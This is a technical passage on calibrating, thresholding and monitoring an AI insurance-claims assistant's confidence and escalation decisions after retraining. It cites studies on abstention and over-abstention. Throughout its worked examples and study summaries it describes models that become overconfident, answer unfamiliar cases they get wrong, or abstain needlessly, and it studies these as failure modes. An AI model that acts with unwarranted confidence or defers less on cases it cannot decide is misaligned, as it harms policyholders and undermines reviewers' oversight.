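The insurer picks the T that makes the reviewers' answers most probable. If T is 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. An old score has to be 0.94 to become 0.80, so if the insurer kept a threshold of 0.80 on the old scores, it would let through claims that the assistant gets right only two-thirds of the time.

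Moon found that training on preferences between responses raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 0.093 on average across four families of open models, while accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling returned the calibration error to about its level before that training, and the scores ranked answers about as well as they had before.

Temperature scaling assumes that one constant suits every case. Platt scaling multiplies the logits by one constant and adds a second, which shifts them up or down. Histogram binning groups cases with similar scores and replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its group. Isotonic regression, which Gupta used on the IT tickets, also merges neighbouring groups so that accuracy never falls as the score rises.

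*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares the four methods on Laya, a model that reads a text and picks from a list of options. Khan and Misri fitted each method separately for each type of question. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated within each type and then averaged over types. This average was 0.143 before recalibration.

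| Method | Labels per type for a clear improvement | Gap on the data used for fitting | Gap on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

The zeros show why the insurer can't judge a recalibration on the same claims it used for fitting. The last column comes from *cross-fitting*, in which the researchers fitted each map on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, in rotation. Even those results were optimistic, because one language model had written all 1,065 test items. When Khan and Misri held out one of the seven test sets at a time, the gap for temperature scaling was 0.099.

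They also found that pooling all question types can hide the problem. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 94.7% but its accuracy was 72.2%. On questions with three to five options, it was underconfident by about 5 points. These errors partly cancelled, so the gap over all questions was only 0.073. Using a single temperature for every type raised the gap to 0.173, because the 12-option questions needed much flatter probabilities and the questions with three to five options needed slightly sharper ones.

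This could easily happen after retraining on escalated claims. If most of those claims were for water damage, the assistant may become overconfident on water damage and stay cautious on theft. A single temperature for all claims would then not properly correct its confidence on either.

### Choosing a threshold with a margin for luck

With calibrated scores, the insurer could go back to the break-even threshold of 0.80. Suppose it also wants to keep selective risk below 7%. A sample with a 5.5% error rate does not establish that, because it may have been a lucky one. The usual safeguard is an upper confidence bound. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which for k errors among n answered claims is the error rate r that solves

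P(k or fewer errors in n claims, if the true rate is r) = 0.05.

If the true rate were higher than r, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The table applies the bound to the insurer's 1,000 claims, using invented counts.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed risk | Bound for one threshold | Bound when choosing among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 780 | 33 | 4.2% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
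| 0.85 | 840 | 41 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 0.80 | 880 | 48 | 5.5% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.70 | 920 | 58 | 6.3% | 7.8% | 8.3% |

If the insurer settled on 0.80 before looking at the results, the bound is 6.9% and the threshold passes. If it tries all four thresholds and keeps the one it likes best, any of them could have passed by luck. *SIFT* (2026) handles this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds, which gives the last column. Now 0.80 fails and the insurer has to use 0.85.

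The insurer can avoid the correction in two ways. The first is the rule in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which amounts to testing thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest to the most lenient, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be selected only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. On these figures, the rule selects 0.80. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the second, choosing the threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another. But if the insurer tested 0.80 on only half of its claims and found 24 errors among 440, the bound would be 7.6%, and the threshold would fail.

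The fixed order has a weakness, because selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. Suppose 400 claims a week score 0.97 or more, and 50 of them are the ones the assistant wrongly refuses because it misreads the exclusion clause. The error rate among those 400 is at least 12.5%, so a list that began at 0.97 would probably fail at its first threshold and leave the insurer with no threshold to use.

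In this example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 costs the insurer a net of only $500 a week. Reviewers see 400 more claims a week, which costs $4,000, but the assistant would have gotten about 70 of those claims wrong, at a cost of $3,500.

Other methods leave a smaller or larger margin. *LEC* (2025) keeps the error rate below the target on average over many possible samples, whereas Clopper–Pearson keeps it there for at least 95% of them. In one test with a 5% target, LEC kept 9.5% more of the right answers than Clopper–Pearson. No threshold in that test was acceptable under a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that errors are rare. On the insurer's 880 answered claims, Hoeffding's bound on the error rate would be 9.6%.

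An operator should also check which error rate a guarantee refers to. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some methods limit the chance that a case is both answered and wrong, which is different from selective risk, the error rate among answered cases. A system that answers 10% of its cases and gets half of those wrong has a rate of 5% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

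All these guarantees assume that future claims come from the same mix as the sample and that the reviewers' labels are right. They also apply only to the exact system the insurer tested. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge*, for example, covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating an answer to selecting it. A new prompt or a batch of new memory entries would void the result just as retraining does. The insurer can usually test the new version on the same 1,000 claims, but it should replace the oldest claims as new audits come in.

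### Separate checks for each type of claim

A model can meet an overall error cap of 7% and still have a much higher error rate on one type of claim. The 95% average in the original example has the same limitation. Methods such as the one in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) are designed to control the risk within each group.

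Separate thresholds can also let a model answer more questions. Khan and Misri aimed for an error rate of 10%. With one threshold on Laya's original scores, the model could answer only 6.9% of questions, because the overconfident type pushed the error rate above the target at almost every threshold. With a separate threshold for each type on the same scores, it answered 45.4%. Recalibrating each type and then using one threshold for all gave 46.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from treating the types separately.

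Recalibration leaves the order of cases unchanged if it applies a single order-preserving map to all of them. With a separate map for each type of claim, a theft claim that scored 0.78 can move above a water-damage claim that scored 0.90, because the maps take account of the type of claim, which the original score did not use properly.

Getting enough labels is difficult. Suppose the 1,000 claims include 50 water-damage claims that the assistant would answer, and it gets 3 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, but the bound is about 15%. Even with no errors, the insurer would need 42 answered claims of a type to get the bound below 7%. It can pool similar types, collect labels for longer, or keep escalating types whose bound is still too high. Khan and Misri's code escalates by default, accepting no answer of a type that has no threshold. For a retrained assistant, this default also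 partly protects against new exceptions, but only if something recognises that the type is new.

### When the scores no longer rank cases

Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score, as happened when GPT-4o-mini gave identical scores on the IT tickets. It may also fail if the model tends to score wrong answers above right ones within a type of claim. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, only merge groups within it, so it would give nearly every claim of that type the same value. Platt scaling can reverse the ranking, since one of its constants can be negative, but the insurer should find out why the ranking was backwards before relying on the reversed scores.

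Partial failures are easier to handle. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a routine that measures accuracy at each confidence level and looks for levels where accuracy falls as confidence rises. The routine merges those levels into one group, and the system doesn't act on any case in it. The insurer would escalate every claim in that group.

If the old score no longer ranks claims by how likely the model is to be right, the insurer needs a new score. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models purely for accuracy on factual questions and compared several scores before and after. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but the models' own confidence signals often got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, most of all in Llama 3.1 8B. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads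 the model's internal activations, held up much better because the researchers fitted a new one to each trained model. Fitting a new probe takes labelled claims beyond those needed for recalibration and for setting the threshold.

A system can improve even when its ranking gets worse. Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, and it fell in 28 of 36 settings, including many where the ranking had deteriorated. In those settings, the models made enough fewer errors overall to outweigh the poorer ranking. The insurer should therefore compare selective risk at the same coverage before it rejects a retrained assistant for a lower AUROC.

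Asking the assistant how confident it is may not be a good replacement. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, then decided whether to stand by each answer. The ratings generally predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The models' chosen confidence labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Kumaran did not study retraining, but if training on resolved claims makes an assistant more willing to commit to an answer, its stated confidence could plausibly rise without its accuracy improving.

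If no available score ranks the claims within a type by how likely the assistant is to get them right, the insurer can only treat them all the same way. The assistant answers all of them if it is right on more than 80%, and escalates all of them otherwise.

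## Testing the retrained model on exceptions it has not seen

The insurer can reset the threshold using only the kinds of claim it already receives, and those can't show what the retrained assistant will do with the first electric-scooter claim. That depends on what the assistant learned from the resolved cases. It may have learned only to decide the former exceptions. It may have learned to defer well in general, so that it also escalates new kinds of claim that it can't decide. Or it may have learned to answer claims that look unusual, whether or not it knows how.

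On former exceptions, all three look the same, with more right answers and fewer escalations. They predict different behaviour on new exceptions:

| What the assistant learned | Escalations of new exceptions | Confidence on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| To decide the former exceptions | No change | No change |
| To defer well in general | More of the claims it would get wrong, fewer of those it would get right | Closer to its accuracy |
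| To answer claims that look unusual | Fewer, whether or not it would be right | Higher, with no gain in accuracy |

The last row is already worth taking seriously because Kang and colleagues found that models fall back on the responses that were common among unfamiliar training examples, and in an escalation log those responses are all decisions.

### Withholding whole kinds of claim

The usual test, on a random tenth of the log, would not separate these possibilities, because that tenth contains the same kinds of claim as the rest. The insurer has to withhold whole kinds:

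1. Sort the log into kinds of claim and set several kinds aside. Keep them out of the training data, the sample for recalibrating the scores and any memory of past cases.
2. Retrain one copy of the assistant on the remaining resolved claims, and a second copy on the same number of routine claims. The second copy shows how much of any change comes from further training of any sort.
3. Run the original assistant and both copies on the same test claims, which include routine claims, former exceptions, near misses and withheld exceptions.
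4. Record each version's answer, confidence score and decision to escalate. The answer matters even when the assistant escalates, because without it nobody can tell a gain in competence from a loss of caution.
5. Compare the versions at the old threshold, which shows what training did to the scores, and again after resetting each version's threshold, which shows how the system would behave in use.

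The routine claims guard against a false success. An assistant that escalated everything would look perfect on the withheld exceptions.

A *near miss* resembles a former exception but needs a different answer. Suppose the assistant used to escalate claims for food that spoiled in a power cut, and was then trained on a batch of them. The policy covers the food unless the supplier cut off the power over an unpaid bill. A reviewer can take a claim from the batch and add a sentence saying that the supplier cut off the power for this reason. An assistant that learned the rule will refuse the claim, while one that learned to approve any spoiled-food claim will approve it. The reviewer can make a second near miss by deleting the cause of the power cut from the original claim, and the assistant should escalate that one.

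The withheld kinds should also be hard for different reasons. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions of four kinds, about invented things, events after the model's training data ends, obscure facts, and values blacked out of a document. Models that did well on any of the first three kinds tended to do well on the other two, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95. Scores on the blacked-out documents had no clear link to the other scores. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented things and first on blacked-out documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented things and eleventh on blacked-out documents. An assistant that escalates claims with missing entries may therefore still answer claims about products it knows nothing about. Şenol and colleagues also found no reliable link between how often a model held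 back and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, so the insurer needs to measure both.

Because every version sees the same claims, only the claims on which the versions differ help show whether retraining changed the escalation rate. Suppose retraining lowers the rate on withheld claims by 10 points. With 200 claims, that might mean 30 that only the old version escalates and 10 that only the new one does, a split that would rarely occur by chance. With 50 claims, the numbers might be 8 and 3, which could easily be chance. But even 200 scooter claims give evidence about only one new kind of claim, so the insurer should repeat the test with other kinds withheld.

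The copies are only for testing, and the version that goes live can train on everything. The results therefore measure how well the training method works. To test the live version itself, the insurer can use kinds of claim that first arrived after the training batch closed.

### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each group has 200 claims, and each cell gives the old version's figure, then the new version's.

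| Claims | Right if made to answer | Average confidence | Escalated | Wrong answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% → 95% | 0.95 → 0.96 | 2% → 1% | 9 → 10 |
| Former exceptions | 60% → 92% | 0.62 → 0.93 | 90% → 15% | 4 → 9 |
| Near misses | 55% → 45% | 0.62 → 0.90 | 88% → 20% | 7 → 86 |
| Withheld exceptions | 50% → 52% | 0.60 → 0.82 | 85% → 40% | 9 → 54 |

The results in the first two rows look good, with the cost of errors and reviews on former exceptions falling from $2,000 to $750. On the near misses, the assistant is now less accurate and far more confident, which shows that it has partly learned to recognise files without learning the rule. On the withheld exceptions, its accuracy has barely changed, but it answers 60% of them instead of 15%, and the cost rises from $2,150 to $3,500. Sending all 200 to reviewers would cost $2,000. This is the pattern to expect if the assistant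 has learned to answer claims that look unusual.

If the model had learned only the former exceptions, the last row would have stayed close to 85% escalated and 0.60 confidence. If it had learned to defer well, confidence would have moved towards 0.52, and most of the claims it still answered would have been right.

Ordinary monitoring would probably miss this failure. If 20 claims a week belong to kinds like the withheld ones, the new version sends wrong answers on about five of them. A 2% audit would catch about one wrong answer every nine weeks.

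No published study appears to have retrained a language model on cases that people resolved after an escalation and then tested it on new kinds of exception. Luo and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that little research had examined how abstention changes during realistic fine-tuning. The available evidence comes from studies that share only some features of this test.

### Training a model to weigh the costs

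The strongest evidence for the hopeful answer comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who tried to change how models escalate as well as measuring it. They built five tasks from records of human decisions:

- whether a hotel guest cancels a booking
- whether a lender approves a loan
- whether readers call a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a person rates higher
- which group a self-driving car should save in an accident

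The model first made a prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy figure in the prompt usually came from a decision tree, such as lenders having approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

The models' thresholds for acting varied widely and did not rise or fall consistently with size. The threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for a much larger model in the same family, but 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for the larger GPT-5-mini. On the driving dilemmas, every model tested escalated at least 68% of cases, with or without the statistic. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy, inferred from its escalations, averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for particular groups of cases the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

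DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under this weighting.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
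| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but did not help it choose when to escalate. It escalated less often, so it acted on too many cases.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The training examples for Qwen3.5-9B showed each step of the reasoning: taking the accuracy from the prompt, subtracting it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplying that by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with 1. With an accuracy of 70% and a ratio of 4, for example, the expected cost of acting is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 times the cost of escalating, so the model should escalate. The training data covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. It did not include the film task, but the fine-tuned model made the right choice in every film test case, under three wordings of the costs. Its lowest score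 on any task was 98.3%.

The model passed the film task, a category withheld from training. But like the training prompts, the film prompts stated an accuracy figure and used the same six cost ratios, so the model only had to repeat a calculation it had practised, without judging its own chance of being right. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the hotel and loan cases, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still followed the template but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. That did little harm at extreme cost ratios, where any figure in that range leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The insurer's ratio of 5 puts the threshold at 80%, in the middle of the made-up range.

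Nobody knows how accurate the assistant is on scooter claims. The study also trained the model on escalation decisions, whereas resolved cases contain only answers. The insurer could use its log to write examples like the study's, such as "the assistant is right on 62% of claims like this, so escalate". It could add examples in which the record shows no past claims of that kind and the right response is to escalate. This might teach the assistant to treat a missing track record as a reason to defer, but nobody has tested it.

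### Acting on doubts the model already has

Li and Gu (2026) report a second hopeful result in *AbstentionOPSD*, without an accuracy figure in the prompt. They trained Qwen3 models on one problem, which asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the rate for the first minutes. The training target came from a copy of the same model with an added instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. After ten updates, they tested the models without that instruction on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science.

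The 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 86.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. On unanswerable graduate-level science questions, its abstention rate nearly tripled, to 72.5%, although the training problem was simple arithmetic. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about as much, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained much less.

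The change depended on the rate being missing from the training problem. When Li and Gu put the rate back and trained on that version instead, abstention stayed near its original level, at 45.8%. The insurer could make good near misses with the same one-sentence edit. This result does not show that training on resolved cases is harmless, though, because the model was again trained to match the instructed copy's behaviour, whereas a resolved case would have supplied a reviewer's answer.

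Before training, the models could usually detect that information was missing. The 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning identified the gap in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but the model still answered 42.7% of those questions. Training cut that share to 4.5%. A probe of the model's internal activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training.

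So a habit of acting on doubt can carry over to new subjects, at least when the model can already detect that something is missing. When a scooter file is complete, there is nothing missing to detect, but the assistant may not have learned the rules. Li and Gu report that longer training made the models abstain more on hard science questions that did have answers, which they treat as a drawback. In a system with reviewers, it could be a benefit if the models would have gotten those questions wrong.

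### Where learned deferral stayed narrow

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result. They trained small models on questions, some with no answer, about who held a job or was married to whom at a given time, then tested the models on three unrelated datasets. The table shows how many times Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly abstained.

| Test set | Unanswerable questions | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
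|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 240 | 36 | 43 | 5 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 240 | 18 | 28 | 8 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 1,531 | 1,266 | 1,052 | 11 |

After reinforcement learning, the model almost never abstained outside its training subject, even though the training had rewarded correct abstention. This may be partly because a correct abstention earned 1 point while a perfect answer earned 2, and only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on everything. The original model wasn't good at deciding when to abstain either, since it also abstained on 1,047 SQuAD questions that had answers.

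Fine-tuning a larger, 7-billion-parameter model gave a more encouraging result. Its correct abstentions on SQuAD rose from 193 to 1,062, while needless ones rose from 19 to 330.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) comes close to the withheld-category design. The researchers added refusal examples covering one to six kinds of fact about individuals, then tested refusal on each kind separately. They found that refusal did not generalise from one kind to another.

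*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests why results vary so much. It separates wrong answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that don't. The ones that don't look alike in the model's internal activations, and after training on some of them, a Llama model refused 82% of others. Wrong answers that do draw on learned material have no common pattern, and training on some generalized poorly to others. If claims work the same way, an assistant could learn to escalate wholly unfamiliar claims but still answer near misses, which resemble familiar ones.

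Varied training data seems to help. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small classifier on a frozen model's activations to decide when to abstain. With one source of training questions, the classifier wrongly abstained on 27% of answerable questions in a dataset it had never seen. With two sources and no more data in total, that fell to 10%. The weight given to each example also matters. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights training examples by how well the model already knows the answer. On one set of questions outside the training data, 87.5% of the resulting model's "I don't know" responses were appropriate, compared with 74.7% after R-Tuning. Both results favour training on many kinds of exception at once, though neither study used resolved escalations.

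### When every available answer is wrong

Other studies test whether a model notices when the right answer is missing from a list of options. In Demir (2026), *Commit or Abstain?*, models read a passage from a US court opinion and choose what an earlier case decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right option with a similarly worded one from another case, making "none of these" the correct choice. Six language models available in October 2026 still chose a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those items. All were run with little or no reasoning, and most were cheaper models.

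Demir also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 labelled items, including some where no option was right. Wrong picks on such items rose from 21.8% to 38.1%, while needless abstentions fell from 58.1% to 7.2%. The model's probability for "none of these" also separated the two kinds of item much better, with its AUROC rising from 0.658 to 0.889. With a stricter threshold, the trained model could probably have beaten the original on both errors. The insurer should therefore check how the assistant ranks withheld claims before concluding from a rise in wrong picks that retraining has damaged its judgment. However, the training and test items shared one design, so this was not a test on new exceptions.

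Counting abstentions and measuring confidence can also lead to opposite conclusions about which model is safer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, removed the right option from 500 medical exam questions and added "insufficient information". The older GPT-4o chose that option on 38.2% of questions, compared with 19.2% for GPT-5. But GPT-4o also gave a wrong answer with high confidence, above 0.80, on 42.8% of questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5. The wording of the added option may have lowered every model's abstention rate, because the questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, even though it was no longer among the options.

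### Stated rules and the wording of the prompt

The insurer may not be able to rely on the assistant to apply a threshold stated in the prompt to new claims. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a prompt that told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 should have led to more abstentions, but it lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

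Larger models may do better. Moon cites an earlier case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90 they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90, then tested it on others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.50 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.30. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of 0.75, both versions went from answering 5% of questions or less to answering more than 90% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

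*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a second example of this fragility. Half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts left out that instruction, the model got none of the unanswerable questions right.

The wording of a prompt can also make a model abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three recent small models logic questions that were either true or false. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. A random word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. The extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

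Ling and colleagues argue that the models were imitating abstention, because they got about 66% of the skipped questions right once the extra option was gone. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because guessing would give 50%, and at the insurer's prices a model with a 66% chance of being right should escalate. One model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models may have had real doubts, and the extra option may have determined whether they acted on them.

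These effects could easily distort a withheld-category test. If every training example of deferral contains the phrase "not recorded", the assistant may escalate withheld claims that contain it and answer the rest. The insurer should run each test claim in several layouts, with and without the escalation instruction. It should also include claims that the assistant can decide but that use the wording of a deferral example. If the escalation rate depends more on the layout than on whether the assistant would be right, a good score on the withheld claims is weak evidence that the assistant will handle the first scooter claim well.

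## Monitoring deferral over months of retraining

Tests before a release compare a new version with the last one, but over a year the insurer may release ten versions, and the claims, reviewers and policies will also change. The escalation rate is the easiest number to track over that time because it takes no extra work to collect, but it can change a lot without any change in how well the assistant judges its limits.

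### Why the escalation rate is a poor gauge

Suppose a quarter of the 10,000 weekly claims are for water damage. The assistant escalates half of those and 10% of the rest, for a total of 1,250 + 750 = 2,000. If a dry spring halves the number of water claims and other claims take their place, escalations drop to 1,500 with the same assistant and the same threshold. A wet autumn can hide a change in the assistant's escalation rate. If water claims rise to 3,750 and a retrained assistant escalates only 37% of them, and still 10% of the rest, the total is still about 2,000.

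Staffing also affects the escalation rate, because a short-staffed insurer may lower the threshold to shorten the queue. Any shift in the scores after retraining affects it as well, as when escalations fell from 20% to 12% in the earlier example. Measures of ranking such as AUROC have a similar weakness. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring loan models, notes that these measures can change with the mix of cases.

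Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access.

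The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. The stretches then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the mix of users and work changed, as the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday with different work.

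Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The published figures don't show how often it should have asked and didn't, and measuring that would take something like an audit sample. Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more informative. Between August and December, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

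### Five measures to follow together

The insurer can separate the possible causes with five measures, most of which it already has the data for.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, from random audits | More wrong answers reaching policyholders, whatever the cause | Small rises, and rare kinds of claim |
| Share of escalated claims on which the assistant's unsent answer was right | Too much caution | Errors on answered claims |
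| Calibration for each type of claim | Scores that no longer match accuracy within a type | Problems in types with few labels |
| Escalations on a frozen set of old claims, rerun for every version | Changes in the assistant, since the claims stay the same | Changes in the traffic |
| Escalations on newly written exceptions | Less caution on unfamiliar claims | Exceptions that nobody thought of |

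The second measure starts at 60% in the claims example. It falls when the assistant learns the easier former exceptions and escalates only the hard ones, so a fall isn't necessarily a bad sign. The measure is more useful when applied only to claims just below the threshold. If the assistant's unsent answers are right on 85% of claims scoring between 0.75 and 0.80, the insurer is paying $10 a claim to avoid an average error cost of $7.50, and the threshold is too strict.

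The frozen set should include routine claims, former exceptions, and claims like the burst-pipe ones, which nobody can decide from the file. If the assistant escalates fewer former exceptions, that may be a success. The burst-pipe claims are especially useful because, as long as the claim form stays the same, no amount of training should make the assistant answer them without the missing fact.

The next table shows what to expect when escalations fall for different reasons. The last two columns apply if the insurer runs those tests at a fixed threshold.

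| Why escalations fell | Selective risk | Unsent answers right | Frozen set | New exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier claims arrived | Same or lower | Depends on the mix | No change | No change |
| The insurer lowered the threshold | Higher | Lower | No change | No change |
| The assistant became more competent | Same or lower | Usually lower | Fewer escalations, mostly replaced by right answers | Little change |
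| The assistant became less cautious | Higher | Varies | Fewer escalations, many replaced by wrong answers | Fewer escalations |

Several causes can operate in the same month, so real results will be less clear-cut. Selective risk is the only one of the five metrics that measures the harm directly, but it is slow to measure.

### How many audits it takes

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether selective risk has risen from 5% to 8% between two periods. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates, the number of audits needed in each period is approximately

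n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. At 160 audits a week, 1,055 audits take about 6.6 weeks. A selective risk of 8% means 240 extra errors a week among 8,000 answered claims. Those errors cost $12,000 a week, so the insurer would lose about $79,000 before the audits were finished.

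It would be better to run all 1,055 audits in the first week after a release. They cost $10,550, which is less than the extra errors cost in one week. The ordinary audits from the seven weeks before the release can be the comparison. If a longer history already shows that the old rate was close to 5%, about 480 audits of the new version are enough.

Small rises are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,150 audits in each period, or a year at the usual rate, and the rise would cost $4,000 a week in the meantime. Running two versions on the same claims is a better way to look for changes of that size.

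Stratifying the audits would shorten the wait to five weeks. The earlier split, which audited doubtful claims more often than safe ones, reduced the typical error in the estimate from 138 claims to 119. About a quarter fewer audits would therefore give the same precision, roughly 785 instead of 1,055.

### Looking every week without raising false alarms

The calculation assumes that the insurer looks at the results once, at the end. If the insurer instead tested each week's audits separately at the 5% level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changed.

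A sequential test lets the insurer check the results as often as it likes. In a simple version, the insurer starts with an evidence score of 1 at each release and updates it after every audited claim. A wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, because wrong answers are 1.6 times as common at an 8% error rate as at 5%. A right answer multiplies it by 0.92 / 0.95, or about 0.97. If the true error rate is 5% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, so 20 is a reasonable alarm threshold.

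If the error rate has risen to 8%, the score takes on average about 400 audits, or two and a half weeks, to reach 20. At 15% it takes about 75 audits, or half a week. At 6% the score tends to shrink, so this version of the test is no use for detecting small rises.

The simple version requires a known starting error rate. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that estimates this rate instead. An operator calculates an upper bound on the error rate in normal conditions and, after each new batch of labels, a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. The lower bound is loose enough to hold at all times simultaneously. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, and the operator may then take the model offline and retrain it.

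A long-running average can hide a recent rise in errors. If the error rate is 5% for 30 weeks and then rises to 8%, the average will take more than 15 weeks to pass 6%, even with perfect measurements. The insurer should therefore restart the average at each release.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of human labels needed by adding labels from a second model. Suppose this second model, the judge, checks every answered claim and marks 7% of the unaudited answers as wrong. Of the 160 audited answers, it marks 12 (7.5%) as wrong, while the human reviewers found 8 (5%). The judge's estimate is therefore about 2.5 points too high, and subtracting that from 7% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%.

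The correction keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the judge is, but the gain in precision depends on how often the judge agrees with the reviewers. If they disagree on 2% of answered claims, 160 audits combined with the judge are about as informative as 360 audits without it. A judge that disagrees on more than about 5% would add noise, and the method includes a way to adjust the judge's weight. The assistant can't usefully judge its own answers, because it would mark them all as right. Zhang and colleagues report earlier and more accurate detection than previous methods in tests on image classifiers, language models and a telecommunications system.

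An operator should keep using some human labels. Monitoring without them relies on assumptions about the model's calibration, which retraining on escalated cases may have damaged.

### How a frozen test set goes stale

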